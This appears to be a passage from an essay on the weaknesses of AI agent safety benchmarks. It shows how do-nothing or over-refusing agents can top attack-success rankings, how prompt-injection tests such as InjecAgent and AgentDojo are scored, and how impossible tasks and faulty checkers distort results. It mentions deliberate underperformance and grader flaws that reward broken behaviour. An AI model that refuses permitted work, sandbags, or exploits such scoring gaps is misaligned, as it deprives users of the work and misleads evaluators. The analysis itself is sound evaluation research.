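An attack success rate counts harmful outcomes, and in a stable system an operator that takes no action causes none. The rate alone can't distinguish a careful operator from an idle one. Incompetence also lowers the rate, because an operator may try to obey an attacker and fail.

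Many benchmarks have this weakness. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 tests of language-model agents by how they treat useful work.

| What the benchmark reports | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 24 |
| Safety and useful work as separate scores | 12 |
| One score that combines both | 3 |
| Safety, with an explicit test for excessive refusal | 1 |

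Li and colleagues point out that the 24 benchmarks in the first row can't distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. Judging by the measures they list, such as the share of successful attacks, leaks or frauds, an agent that did nothing would probably get the best possible score on about 20 of them, but at least three others might penalise it. SafeToolBench measures how many dangerous plans a system detects, and a system that returns nothing detects none. SafeRAG includes a denial-of-service attack, which presumably succeeds if the system gives no answer. AgentMisalignment counts deliberate underperformance as a fault. The estimate of 20 comes from short descriptions, and running an agent that returns nothing on all 24 would give the actual number.

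Capable models can score the same as that idle agent. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on 50 cases from InjecAgent, which hides an attacker's instructions in the data that an agent reads, and no attack succeeded against ten of the models. Those ten may have resisted well, or the attacks may have been too weak to test them. In either case, a do-nothing agent would tie with them for first place.

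A do-nothing agent could also check one of Li and colleagues' odder results. On a similar test, AgentDojo, they report that attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% of the time against Grok 4.20, which was the least safe model on two of the other three benchmarks. They calculated the rate by subtracting a "security" score from 1. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would have reversed the ranking. They defend the result by noting that models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's separate settings, but a reversed scale would produce the same agreement. An agent that returns nothing can't carry out a hidden instruction, so its true attack success rate has to be 0%, and a calculated rate of 100% would mean the scale was reversed.

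An agent can also earn credit for useful work by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that gives empty answers passes τ-bench's impossible requests and so succeeds on 38% of all the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o succeeds on 35%. If the empty agent's result were set to zero on a normalised scale, the GPT-4o agent's score would be negative. Scoring the impossible requests separately would expose the problem, and requiring the agent to tell the customer why it can't help would remove most of it.

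The result applies to the original τ-bench. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* that the survey behind the result ended in March 2025, before the successor τ²-bench appeared.

### Proving that a task is still solvable

A test that demands useful work under difficult conditions can also go wrong by demanding something that no operator could do. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with scripted solutions. Its benchmark, Boundary-Bench, runs coding agents on 89 command-line tasks from an existing test, Terminal-Bench, under security policies like those of a large company. Under the strictest policy, an agent can reach only approved internet sites, can write to only a few folders, and has no administrator rights.

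Terminal-Bench supplies a reference script that completes each task. Davidovich and colleagues ran these scripts under the strictest policy, and 50 still worked. They wrote new solutions that comply with the policy for another 32 tasks. The remaining seven tasks are impossible under that policy because it forbids something each task requires.

Seven of the 89 tasks are impossible, and including them exaggerates the effect of the strictest policy. Over all 89 tasks, the policy lowers Grok 4.5's success rate by 7.1 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 18.3 points. Over the 82 solvable tasks, the drops are 2.4 and 13.5 points. The impossible tasks therefore account for about two-thirds of Grok 4.5's apparent loss and about a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's.

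The scripts also predict which tasks agents will struggle with. The twelve agents' average success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose original solution still works under the policy, and from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a new solution. The two groups were about equally difficult without the policy, so a tester can use the scripts to learn which tasks a policy will affect before running any agents.

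A successful script shows that a task is solvable, but failure rules out only the approach that the script took, as the 32 rewritten solutions demonstrate. Calling a task impossible takes an argument based on what the task requires and what the policy forbids.

Solvable tasks can also be scored incorrectly. Five of Terminal-Bench's checking programs required details that the tasks did not specify, such as a tool's exact location. In one task, agents had built the right tool in a folder where they were allowed to write, but the checking program did not cover that folder. Davidovich and colleagues added the folder to the check, and the success rate under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6%.

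The same method would also work for the nuclear control room. If a script followed the emergency procedure for the coolant leak and maintained all six safety functions, it would prove that the leak is survivable. Nobody yet knows how many of the losses in those sessions a better team could have prevented.

A reference solution also tests only the path it takes. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a tool in τ²-bench adds mobile data to suspended phone lines, although its description says the line must be active. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this fault, so all of them could pass without revealing it. When the researchers built 1,120 runs that trigger it, the scoring program rewarded the faulty tool every time and failed a corrected version.
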